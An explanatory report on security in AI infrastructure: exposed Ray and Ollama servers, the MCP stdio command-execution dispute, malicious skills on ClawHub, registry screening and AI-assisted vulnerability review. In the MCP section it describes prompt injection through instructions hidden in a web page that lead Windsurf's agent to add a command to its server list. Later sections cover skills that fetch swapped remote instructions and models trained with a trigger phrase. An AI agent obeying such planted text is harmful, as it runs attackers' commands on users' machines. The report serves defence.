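Many Ray clusters were left exposed, and by March 2024 attackers were exploiting them. When TechTarget asked how widespread the attacks were, Oligo Security's researchers would say only that there were many vulnerable machines and that they had seen the same attackers in several environments. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside. According to Plushcap's summary of *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, the tool cannot confirm what is running on those ports. It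 was useful to operators who thought to run it, but those most at risk were presumably the ones who had never considered whether their clusters were exposed.

Ray 2.52.0, which was out by late November 2025, added the promised login two years after it was promised. It can require a secret token from anyone who submits a job, but only if the operator switches this on. VulnCheck, a company that can issue CVEs, gave the unsafe default a new identifier, which the CVE programme withdrew within a week. According to the entry for *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) in the National Vulnerability Database, it was withdrawn because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the older CVE already covered the problem. According to VulnCheck's original text, Anyscale planned to turn the token on by default in a later release. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified on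 24 October 2026, still marks the original flaw as disputed and describes the token as something customers "can choose to use", so an operator should check that it is on.

A maker's written security model can determine whether a weakness gets an identifier, and scanners depend on identifiers. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* lists every Ray version up to 2.49.2 as affected, with no solution available. A scanner relying on that entry would flag an older cluster on a well-isolated network, where the risk is small, but not a 2.52.0 cluster that is open to the internet with token authentication turned off.

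Other makers take responsibility for flaws that depend on the operator's settings. In September 2026 researchers found that Bifrost, an AI gateway, let strangers run commands on its host if the operator had left the management login off. Bifrost's developers fixed the flaw in a new release, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). They could have blamed the operator's settings, but that defense would have been weaker than Anyscale's because people don't install a gateway to run operating-system commands.

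### The commands that MCP runs

The second dispute is harder to settle because the software does need to start programs. An AI application can run an MCP server on its own machine and exchange text with it through standard input and output, a method called the stdio transport. The application passes a command to MCP's official software development kit (SDK), and the SDK runs that command to start the server.

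On 15 April 2026 the company OX Security published an advisory pointing out that the SDK runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running it. This does no harm when the developer wrote the command into the program. It becomes dangerous when an application lets its users add MCP servers through a web form, because they can then run commands on the application's host.

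OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. Letta, a service for building agents, offered only two network connection types in its form, but its server also accepted stdio, which starts a command on the server, from anyone who altered the request. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave session tokens to visitors who had not logged in, and more than 915 copies of it were on the public internet. In Windsurf, a coding editor, an attack could go through the AI agent, which was able to edit the file that lists MCP servers. Instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent add a command to that file, and the editor then ran the command without asking the user.

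OX wanted Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the SDK so that developers would either fix a list of permitted commands in advance or set a flag explicitly allowing unsafe execution. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that one such change would protect every project downstream. Anthropic declined, replying that the behaviour is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design represents "a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic made no separate public statement, so its position is publicly known through OX.

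Other makers gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for AI applications, told OX that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's developers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, the makers reason that a universal standard has to leave developers free to start whatever programs they need. It is also unclear whom OX should have asked. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX first wrote to the company.

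The best reply to OX, from the security company ARMO, is that developers' machines are full of files that run commands, such as editor tasks, Git hooks and package installation scripts. Programming languages also have standard functions for starting other programs, and no one issues a CVE for those. On this view, whoever connected a web form to such a function is responsible for the flaw. Letta's developers could have rejected stdio requests on their server without Anthropic's help.

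That seems right about where the mistake lies, but a maker can still reduce the chance of it. Developers call the SDK's function through a class named `StdioServerParameters`, which gives no more hint of danger than `recv_pyobj` did. OX's flag would at least have given reviewers a word to search for. But OX's own example sets the flag for a fixed, harmless command, and if every legitimate program needs the flag, developers will copy it without thinking. A better design would treat commands written by the developer differently from commands that arrive while the program is running.

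OX's headline numbers are much larger than what it demonstrated. OX's count of 150 million downloads includes repeat installations and applications that never take a command from a user. Its figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate, and it found 7,374 on the public internet. But its table of ten affected products supports its argument that fixing products one by one works poorly. At publication, the table listed three as patched, one as carrying a warning, and six as only reported.

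LiteLLM was among the three. *Security Update*, by its chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), describes four changes. The gateway now accepts only seven launch programs for stdio servers, including Python, Node and Docker. It rejects other commands when a request arrives. It checks again before starting a server, which catches entries saved before the update. Only administrators may now use the pages for testing a server before adding it.

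The last change, restricting the test pages to administrators, probably matters most because it removes most of the people who could try an attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) records that any valid key was enough before version 1.83.7, including one issued to a junior employee for asking a model questions. The list of permitted launchers offers less protection because it includes Python, which can run anything, and LiteLLM checks only the launcher's name, not what the user tells it to do. Flowise, another tool for building agents, had already tried a similar list and also stripped special characters, but OX got past it with an option of `npx`, a permitted launcher that is also on LiteLLM's list.

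Dholakia and Jaffer stress that strangers without a key could not exploit the flaw. That is true of the flaw by itself, but in practice, keeping strangers out depended on a login that some operators had set to "sk-1234" and that could itself be bypassed until later fixes.

### What makers promise in writing

An operator can read a maker's security policy in minutes and learn which reports the maker will treat as flaws, and so which risks the maker will never fix. The first three rows below cover widely used software for serving models, and the others cover how MCP developers divide the security work.

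| Component | What the maker provides | What the maker leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A server that only its own machine can reach after installation | Any login, once others can reach it |
| vLLM | A newer engine, on by default, without the unsafe pickle messages | A secure network for anyone who still runs the old engine |
| Ray | An optional token from version 2.52.0 | Switching the token on and isolating the cluster |
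| MCP SDKs | Fixes for injection flaws and login bypasses, coordinated across languages | Isolation of local servers |
| HashiCorp's Vault MCP server | A local connection by default | Keeping it local, and any weakness in the AI model |

Ollama, which runs models on a user's own hardware, partly meets the demand for closed defaults. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that it listens only on the local machine after installation, but that its local interface needs no login. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), its maintainers have made clear that they don't plan to add one. A person who changes one setting to use the server from another machine therefore removes all of its protection. The maintainers could keep the easy local setup and require a password only when somebody opens the server to other machines. The database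 Redis has worked roughly like this since 2016.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers are blunter in their policy, writing that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run code once somebody starts it. This covers what happens between the application and the server, but OX's typical attacker is a third party, a website visitor who chooses which program starts. The project's *Security Best Practices* comes closer to addressing that attacker. It requires an application that installs local servers with one click to show the user the whole command and get explicit approval, and it recommends running the server in a sandbox. An approval screen would have helped Windsurf's users but not Letta, where the attacker was the user giving approval.

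The Model Context Protocol project also publishes example servers. Its *Security Policy* for them warns that they are for teaching and not ready for production, and the project accepts no vulnerability reports about them. This is fair notice to anyone who reads the policy, but example servers are meant to be copied, and ShadowMQ spread through developers who copied working code.

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* is a better example for other makers. Vault stores an organisation's passwords and keys, so a careless connection to an AI model could do serious harm. HashiCorp recommends running the server only on the local machine, describes how a malicious server can override tools from a trusted one, and lists what its threat model excludes. Operators may disagree with those exclusions, but they can read them before installing the server.

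### Counting open servers

Either side can cite counts of AI services open to the internet, but the counts need careful interpretation. A scanner tries to connect to a huge number of addresses on the port a product normally uses, which for Ollama is 11434. If a machine answers, the scanner sends a harmless request, such as one for the list of installed models, and identifies the product from the reply. Search services such as Shodan and Censys collect such results so that researchers needn't run their own scans. Some researchers also test whether the servers respond to prompts. For example, the security company Intruder sent "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model, to check whether they would respond to an unknown user.

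In the widest recent count, the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2%, or roughly 700, had an HTTP authentication gate (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). A server with such a gate returns a standard refusal to any request without credentials. Strangers cannot necessarily use the other 98%, because a scan that looks for this refusal can miss other kinds of login. Many web applications send every visitor a normal page and then display their own login form, and some services reveal their version to anyone but require a key for everything else.

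Even for a single product, Ollama, counts range from about 1,100 to about 175,000 servers. The lowest count, described by Tailscale, comes from an early search by Cisco's Talos team that found most of its servers within ten minutes. The highest comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys that added up hosts over repeated scans. A home computer whose internet address keeps changing can appear many times in such a total. Most of the groups publishing counts sell security products. An exception is insecurestack, an individual researcher whose *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* gives a figure between these two.

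| Count of Ollama servers | Number | What else the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, repeated scans | about 175,000 | Hosts operate outside any platform's monitoring |
| insecurestack | about 25,000 | Strangers can delete or replace models |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | 12,269 | None required a login |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026, as Cornelißen reports | 7,675 | 54.8% showed signs of outside access |
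| Cisco Talos, as Tailscale reports | just over 1,100 | About 20% had models available |

The fall from LeakIX's figure to Rapid7's may not reflect progress, because the two companies scan differently. They even disagree on which country has the most open servers. LeakIX put the United States first with 1,829 and Germany fourth with 1,364, while Rapid7 put Germany first with 1,306 and the United States third with 1,097. Repeated counts by one company are a better guide to the trend. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63% growth in exposed AI infrastructure over nine months. That growth may only mean that more people run AI services, with the same proportion leaving them exposed.

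An exposed server may also offer an attacker very little. Four-fifths of the Talos servers had no model available, though strangers could still upload one. Others may run a patched version or be public on purpose, and some are decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake servers that Lenhard's company set up to look like careless installations of LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. Researchers who don't filter out such decoys will count them as real.

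The decoys are better evidence of danger than the scans. The first malicious request reached Lenhard's decoys within five hours, and over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,100 per decoy per day. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for model lists, versions and similar information, and only 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Wiz's decoys recorded more serious activity, including stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

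Rapid7 read the model lists of real servers and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of them. On 3,091 servers the list included odd marker names, some of which contained the server's own address, and 1,817 held models loaded from a bare internet address. Some servers must have had both. An owner might occasionally load a model from a bare address, and one intruder could have left thousands of markers. Still, a marker shows that the server accepted a change from somebody, which a port scan can't show.

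Ollama's open servers are a problem for both views. The maker shipped a closed default and thousands of operators opened it, which suggests that defaults alone won't protect people who want remote access. But because Ollama had no login as a second barrier, changing one setting gave strangers full use of the server. LiteLLM does have a login, and about nine in ten exposed gateways rejected the example key. The comparison is rough, since companies probably run most of the gateways and hobbyists many of the Ollama servers, but it still favours asking makers to ship a login. The flaws in LiteLLM's login are a good reason for operators to isolate a component even if it has a login.

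### What an operator's review should contain

Operators can't wait for makers to settle this, and they can do most of what they need to without reading source code. The first step is to list every AI component in use, along with who looks after it, what it can reach and who can reach it. Besides asking staff, a reviewer should check which programs accept network connections on each machine, search developers' laptops for MCP configuration files, and look through the company's bills for model providers that nobody mentioned.

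A bill of materials adds detail to that list. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and datasets as well as software. Each software entry gives a name, a version, a supplier and usually a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. A model's entry should give the registry it came from, the exact revision, the hash and the file format, because a publisher can replace a file without changing its name. Tools can produce the software part by reading the installed packages. Someone usually has to write much of the rest by hand, since many applications don't record which models they use. The operator can then check the list against each new CVE.

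A bill of materials doesn't normally record settings, so a Ray cluster has the same entry whether its token authentication is on or off. The inventory therefore needs a column for the settings that the maker left to the operator. Reviewers can find these in the maker's security policy.

Network isolation comes next. For Ollama, insecurestack recommends making the server reachable only from its own machine again, or putting it behind a private network or a proxy that requires a login. The same advice suits most inference servers. Outgoing traffic needs as much attention, because a hijacked component has to send stolen data somewhere. The MCP project's *Security Best Practices* suggests a proxy that stops servers from fetching internal addresses, which also blocks most server-side request forgery. The reviewer should then test these restrictions from outside the company's network, since a firewall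 rule may look right but fail to block traffic.

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its job requires. OX advises operators to run MCP services in a sandbox and to avoid granting full disk access or the ability to run system commands. An MCP server that looks up customers needs only a database account that can read one table. Similarly, a key should work for one application, reach only the models that application uses, and have a spending limit and an expiry date. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), a paper from an industry group, treats identity and access as a separate subject from the supply chain. That makes sense for agents, because an agent that has an employee's full permissions can misuse all of them after a single prompt injection.

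A hijacked release can still arrive as an ordinary update, which is one reason some operators wait a few days before installing a new version.

### A ten-person team

Suppose a ten-person company summarises planning applications for builders. It has no security specialist, so two developers set aside two days for the review. They spend the first morning listing the components and find more than they expected.

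| What they find | What is wrong | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama on an office computer | Open to the internet so that one developer can work from home | Local access only, with a private network for remote staff |
| A LiteLLM gateway | Everyone shares the example administrator key | A new administrator key for two people, and a separate key for each user |
| A rented Ray cluster for overnight jobs | Token off, dashboard open to any address | Token on, access only from the company's own network |
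| An MCP server for the customer database | Uses the database owner's password | An account that can read one table |
| Three MCP servers on laptops | Nobody remembers installing two of them | Two removed, one moved into a sandbox |

That afternoon they generate a bill of materials for the three shared machines. The tool misses two models and a file that someone copied from another project. They add the models by hand with their hashes, and write the source project's name beside the file so that anyone who later reads about a flaw in that project will know to check the file.

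They begin the second day with the most urgent repairs, closing Ollama and Ray to the internet. Then one of them disconnects a phone from the office network and tries each address again. Ollama still responds, because the office router has an undocumented forwarding rule. Without the outside test, they would have marked Ollama as closed. Strangers may already have had access, so they also check Ollama's model list for names they don't recognise. They replace every key that the gateway or the Ray cluster could read, because a stolen key still works after a setting is changed.

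The new keys also limit how much a future mistake can cost. The old shared key had no spending limit. The developers give each of the ten employees a key with a $50 monthly limit and the overnight job a key with a $300 monthly limit. If all of these keys leaked in the same month, thieves could spend at most $800. The administrator key can override the limits, so the two people who hold it keep it out of the applications.

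Strangers write the planning applications that the model reads, and the developers can't remove the risk that an applicant will hide instructions in one. The database account limits the damage because it only lets the model look up a row in one table. The model could still copy a customer's details into a summary that goes to somebody else, so the team decides the job that reads applications doesn't need the customer database and disconnects it.

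## The case for screening in registries and marketplaces

The ten-person team spent two days on its review without reading any component's source code. It could have read one short agent skill carefully, but not an inference server, and it would have had to start again with each new version. Most small users are in the same position, and nearly all of them download from a handful of registries. The argument for screening there is that a registry's operator can check each upload once on behalf of thousands of users.

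Screening in the registry could save users a very large amount of time. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) mentions a text classifier on Hugging Face with more than 655,000 downloads. If only a tenth of those downloads came from separate people, and each person spent ten minutes checking the file, together they would spend almost 11,000 hours on a check that Hugging Face could do once.

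An operator can also compare uploads. A user who sees an odd installation step in one skill may not suspect anything, but an operator who finds the same step in 300 skills has good reason to block them all, and can do so for every user at once.

But the benefit of screening depends on what the operator checks. TrendAI found that MCP servers with a directory's "verified" mark did about as badly as servers without it.

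### What operators check now

Hugging Face and ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, publish fairly detailed accounts of their screening. PyPI and the official MCP Registry do much less screening before making an item available.

| Registry | What the operator checks | When | What happens to a flagged item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Every file for malware, and pickle files for the functions they fetch | At each change to a repository | Visitors see a warning |
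| PyPI, as of 2025 | Packages that users or security companies report | After publication | Administrators can block installation while they investigate |
| MCP Registry, 2025 preview | The publisher's right to use the server's name | Before listing | Maintainers can remove the entry |
| ClawHub | A skill's instructions, files and requested permissions | Before publication | A warning or a block, depending on the verdict |

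According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scan can take a few minutes, and a file without a badge may still be waiting to be scanned or may have caused an error. Anyone who downloads a file before its scan finishes gets it unchecked. The first scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, which doesn't cover attacks through pickle. A second scan therefore reads the instructions in each pickle file without running them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists every function or module the file would import and highlights the suspicious ones.

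Two security companies add their own scan results. Protect AI has scanned models on Hugging Face since October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*, and looks for attacks in several file formats. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, code inside a model file isn't always malicious. If a scan finds a file unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, but its documentation doesn't describe blocking downloads.

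PyPI makes a new package available as soon as it is uploaded. Security companies and volunteers scan new uploads on their own initiative and report what they find, and since 2024 PyPI's administrators have been able to quarantine a reported project. This can work quickly, but somebody may install a malicious package before anyone reports it.

The MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, while their code is stored in other registries such as PyPI. Its maintainers check that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. They leave scanning to the registries that hold the code and to the directories that reuse the entries. For a server published through PyPI, the MCP Registry therefore relies on PyPI for scanning, and PyPI relies largely on outsiders.

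Some operators also screen only for their larger customers. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its marketplace of add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. In August it began scanning the add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. This restriction conflicts with the argument for central screening, since small companies are the least able to check add-ons themselves.

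### From pickle to safetensors

A pickle scanner has to recognise every dangerous function that an attacker might name. Switching to the safetensors format removes that task, because safetensors has no instruction for fetching or calling a function. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header and then the model's numbers. The header lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the loader uses this list to copy the numbers into memory. An attacker would have to find a programming mistake in the loader, whereas with pickle the attacker only has to use a documented feature.

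Changing format would deal with most of the flaws that scanners currently flag. Nguyen and colleagues examined 289 flagged models that appear in public code and found a deserialization flaw in 237 of them. But the change has been slow. Hugging Face's page on pickle, written when safetensors was still an experiment, predicted that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon". *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, still called the use of pickle a pervasive security problem. For people who can't change format yet, the company offers a tool that lets a pickle file import only functions from an approved list.

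Safetensors doesn't protect against code shipped beside the weights. Some models need their own Python code to run, and their publishers keep it in the same repository. The Transformers library will run that code if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true, and the code can then do anything the developer's own program can. Researchers have also found model repositories whose settings files trigger code during loading.

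You also can't tell from the file format whether a model's weights are trustworthy. Someone can train a model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears and then save it as a valid safetensors file.

### Flagged models that developers still use

Even when a scan finds a problem, developers may never see the warning. The best evidence is a study by Nguyen and colleagues, published in October 2026. They began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The database covers deserialization flaws, backdoors in a model's structure, and unsafe operations that run when somebody uses the model. The researchers then searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name.

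They found 3,757 of the models in at least one project, with 21,313 references altogether. They also looked for places where the models had spread further.

| Where the researchers found flagged models or their descendants | Number |
|---|---|
| GitHub repositories that name a flagged model | 5,040 |
| Web applications on Hugging Face that name one | 1,239 |
| Models that somebody fine-tuned from a flagged one | 419 |
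| Software packages from repositories that name one | 185 |

One of the flagged models is the text classifier with 655,000 downloads. Its name appears in 449 repositories and 82 web applications, and people have fine-tuned 24 other models from it. Only four of those use safetensors, while the other 20 kept the older format.

These numbers show possible exposure, and the researchers caution that they don't show attacks. A program can mention a model without loading it, and a flag can be a false alarm. The model with the most references, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face published for testing software. JFrog gives a clearer example, in which scanners on the site marked a harmless test file as unsafe even though it was named to indicate that any detection is a false positive. But the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, so the true number of references is probably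 higher.

To see how developers load the models, the researchers analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They turned each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and looked for recurring patterns around the names of flagged models. Usually the name went into a loading function, either directly or through a variable. Sometimes it passed through a helper function or a condition first. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. The conditions covered ordinary matters, such as whether the program already had a copy of the model.

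In a narrower analysis, they looked for code that loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw. They found 554 such places and judged 553 vulnerable. In 272, the loading function offered no protection against unsafe deserialization. In another 261, the function offered protection, but the developer had left the setting out or turned it off. The remaining 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow models with unsafe operations.

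The 261 probably include some safe cases. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has restricted what a pickle file can run unless the developer turns the protection off. A program that doesn't specify the setting is dangerous with an old version of PyTorch and much safer with a new one. Transformers also loads a safetensors file by default when the repository has one. More importantly, the researchers found that developers left the decision to whichever defaults they happened to have.

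Nguyen and colleagues conclude that scanning model files is not enough, because the warning stays on the model's web page while the unsafe model is used in other people's programs. A developer who copies a line of code that downloads the model may never visit the page. Python developers can run tools that check their packages against public lists of vulnerabilities, but the researchers found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest adding a warning or an approval step to the shared download functions that many frameworks call.

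The most important of those functions, `hf_hub_download`, belongs to Hugging Face, so the registry could make this change itself. The study is therefore a better argument against warnings that nobody sees than against screening. Blocking every flagged model would be harder to justify while false alarms are common, since it would break the 350 repositories that use Hugging Face's own test model.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

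ClawHub shows what can happen when a marketplace grows faster than its screening. Daily submissions of agent skills rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 by early February, according to Snyk. Around then, Koi (2026), which sells protection against malicious skills, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. By 16 February the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had reached 824.

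Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills were advertised as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or keeping other software up to date, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. Each came with professional-looking documentation and listed a helper program that the user had to install first. The helper was malware that stole passwords, browser data and keys.

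This is hard for a scanner to catch because the skill contained only instructions to download the malware from elsewhere. On Windows, the download was a password-protected archive that antivirus programs couldn't open. A person reading the instructions would have been more likely to notice, since a video summariser has no obvious need for a separate program in a locked archive. Two other skills were harder to catch by reading because their search function worked as promised, but one line among hundreds gave an outsider control of the machine.

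OpenClaw responded in February by sending skills to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. OpenClaw says it packed each skill into one file, computed a hash and looked for an existing result. If there was none, VirusTotal's language model read the instructions and scripts and described what they did. OpenClaw approved harmless skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily. It cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language without containing any known malware.

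That caution was justified, because Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five malicious skills still available between February and May. One had the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub's audit had passed it. Another included a file so large that many scanners would skip it. Two contained no conventional malware. One of these directed users who asked financial questions to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other pooled money from many people's agents to promote a cryptocurrency token. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers' accounts.

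The new screening probably explains part of the difference between 824 and five, but the two counts don't measure how much it helped. Koi examined the whole marketplace, while Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined.

In June OpenClaw moved the check ahead of publication. An AI agent now receives the findings of several scanners, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and decides whether the skill is clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw found that its three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, contrary to its expectations, and cites this as a reason to have an AI agent weigh the findings. Each published skill also has a card showing who made it, what it can do and what the check found. OpenClaw verifies these details itself.

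A later, simpler rule may be more useful. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that one of the scanners cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until the scanner's maker releases a fix. A marketplace doesn't have to accept files it cannot check. The same rule for oversized files would have stopped one of Unit 42's five skills.

### False trust, later changes and small makers

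Critics of screening worry that a badge makes people careless. In November 2026 the security company AIR found a campaign that spread a Windows trojan through fake copies of popular skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that one of the fakes was still listed on skills.sh, another marketplace, with three independent audits marked "PASS". Someone who saw those results might reasonably have decided not to check the skill themselves.

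The operators reply that they never promised safety. Hugging Face says its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users must check files themselves. OpenClaw calls its audits strong signals but not a guarantee, and tells people to install only what they "understand and trust". These warnings are honest, but they leave the checking to small users, who can't do it according to the argument for screening. A label reading "no known malware found in version 2.1" would be less likely to mislead than one reading "Pass".

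Too many warnings can also be a problem. In June, OpenClaw published results for 67,453 skill versions, of which it had rated 206 as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. Users who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably start to ignore them. OpenClaw now gives a separate risk level for how much power a skill has, so that a useful skill with access to someone's account need not look like malware.

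Another objection is that an item can change after approval. Some changes pass through the registry. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added malicious code later. Operators have a good answer to these changes, because Hugging Face scans every change and ClawHub audits every new version. Users can also set their software to download one exact version of a model, which protects them until they choose to update.

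Changes made outside the registry are much harder to deal with. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a test from June in which a security company published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. The skill passed every check, and the company then replaced the content at that address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) names the company as AIR and reports its claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents. Daily scans of the skill's files would have missed the swap because the files did not change. A marketplace could refuse skills that take instructions from an outside address, or require publishers to upload the instructions with the skill. Either rule would exclude some useful skills, but without one, a publisher could rewrite the instructions after the skill was approved.

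The last objection is that a false "malicious" label could end a lone developer's project, though a large company can survive one. ClawHub also checks publishers' accounts for signs of abuse every day, and it can act against an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that blocked makers can download the scan results, correct the skill and submit a new version, and that banned makers can appeal. The rules set no deadline for answering an appeal. Screening itself probably delays most makers only slightly, since automated checks don't leave them waiting for a human reviewer.

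OpenClaw has also released its scanning tool so that makers can test a skill before submitting it, though some of the scanners require the maker's own account with companies such as OpenAI. An attacker can use the same tool to keep adjusting a malicious skill until it passes. ClawHub's final verdict also considers the publisher's moderation history, which is harder to test against in private.

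## The case for letting AI systems review the code

Registries screen mostly for malicious code. Their scanners rarely detect an inference server that accepts unauthenticated requests, or a gateway that inserts user input directly into a database query, because accidental flaws look much like working code. Finding them requires reading the program, and people who can do that well are scarce and expensive. The case for AI review is that models can now do much of this work for components that nobody would have paid to audit.

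OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) argues that finding serious flaws used to take rare expertise and deep familiarity with a system, and that models have removed this bottleneck. It cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Teams that small seldom include a security specialist.

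AI models have quickly become much better at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). They can now also fix flaws cheaply. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gave three AI coding agents known flaws to fix, and each succeeded in 86% or 87% of trials, at $0.89 to $1.43 per trial in model fees. A patch counted as a success only if the attacks on the flaw stopped working and the project's own tests still passed.

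Both tests use confirmed flaws. In a real review, nobody knows in advance which of the flaws a model reports are genuine, and finding out takes most of the effort.

### From a target to a tested patch

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how such a review works in a programme OpenAI set up with Trail of Bits. ShadowMQ, the unsafe message handling that Oligo traced through several inference servers, is a good example to illustrate the steps, although Oligo's work predates the programme.

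Security engineers first ask a project's maintainers where help would be most useful. They also need a threat model, which a language model can draft if the project has none. For an inference server, the threat model has to state whether the server may trust other machines on its network.

The model can start its search from old CVEs. A program extracts the pattern behind each flaw, and the model looks for the same pattern in the new code. Given the Llama Stack flaw, the model would look for other places where the code passes network messages to pickle.

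Another method is fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers only to approved defenders, to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. The model set up fuzzing for a dozen entry points in less than a day. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* estimates that one of the company's experts would have needed two to three weeks, while OpenAI gives the estimate as "at least several weeks".

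Engineers can also run two implementations of the same standard on the same inputs and investigate any difference. This could work well for inference servers, since several offer the same interface to applications. If one server requires a key for a request and another doesn't, a reviewer should find out why.

A missing login check doesn't crash anything, so fuzzing won't find it. It is a logic bug, in which the program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. That is encouraging for small projects, which could copy one without building much around it.

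Next, somebody has to reproduce the finding. For ShadowMQ, the reviewer would start the server on an isolated machine, send it a harmless test message and check whether the message made the server run code. A crash needs more care, because the fault may lie in the test program. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes checking whether the test called the library's functions in the right order and whether it skipped a validation step that real input would go through.

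In the Patch the Planet pipeline, other AI agents try to reject each finding as false or as a duplicate. Trail of Bits engineers review every security issue by hand before a maintainer sees it. They also correct the severity ratings, since the models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. The model can draft a patch, which the engineers test and submit in the way the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide whether to accept the patch and when to tell the public about the issue.

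vLLM's maintainers might therefore have left their old engine as it was, even with a patch in front of them. Large repairs like that one are also where the agents do worst. In OpenSSF's trials, success fell to 75% when the correct patch changed 14 or more lines.

People also decide what counts as a flaw, usually before the search begins. Trail of Bits found that a project's written security policy was "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms, and it recommends a file listing the documents AI reviewers should consult. This saves time when the policy is sensible, but an AI reviewer that followed Anyscale's policy would have dismissed the most important finding, Ray's lack of a login.

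### Patch the Planet's first week, and LiteLLM

OpenAI announced Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026. In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). By the time Trail of Bits reported, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. More reports were going through private channels, and both companies say hundreds of problems were found.

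Some of the 37 merged changes added tests, automated checks or ordinary features rather than fixing vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. At python.org, for instance, it added a scanner that checks the automated build steps for security mistakes on every change, which could prevent flaws long after the engineers have left.

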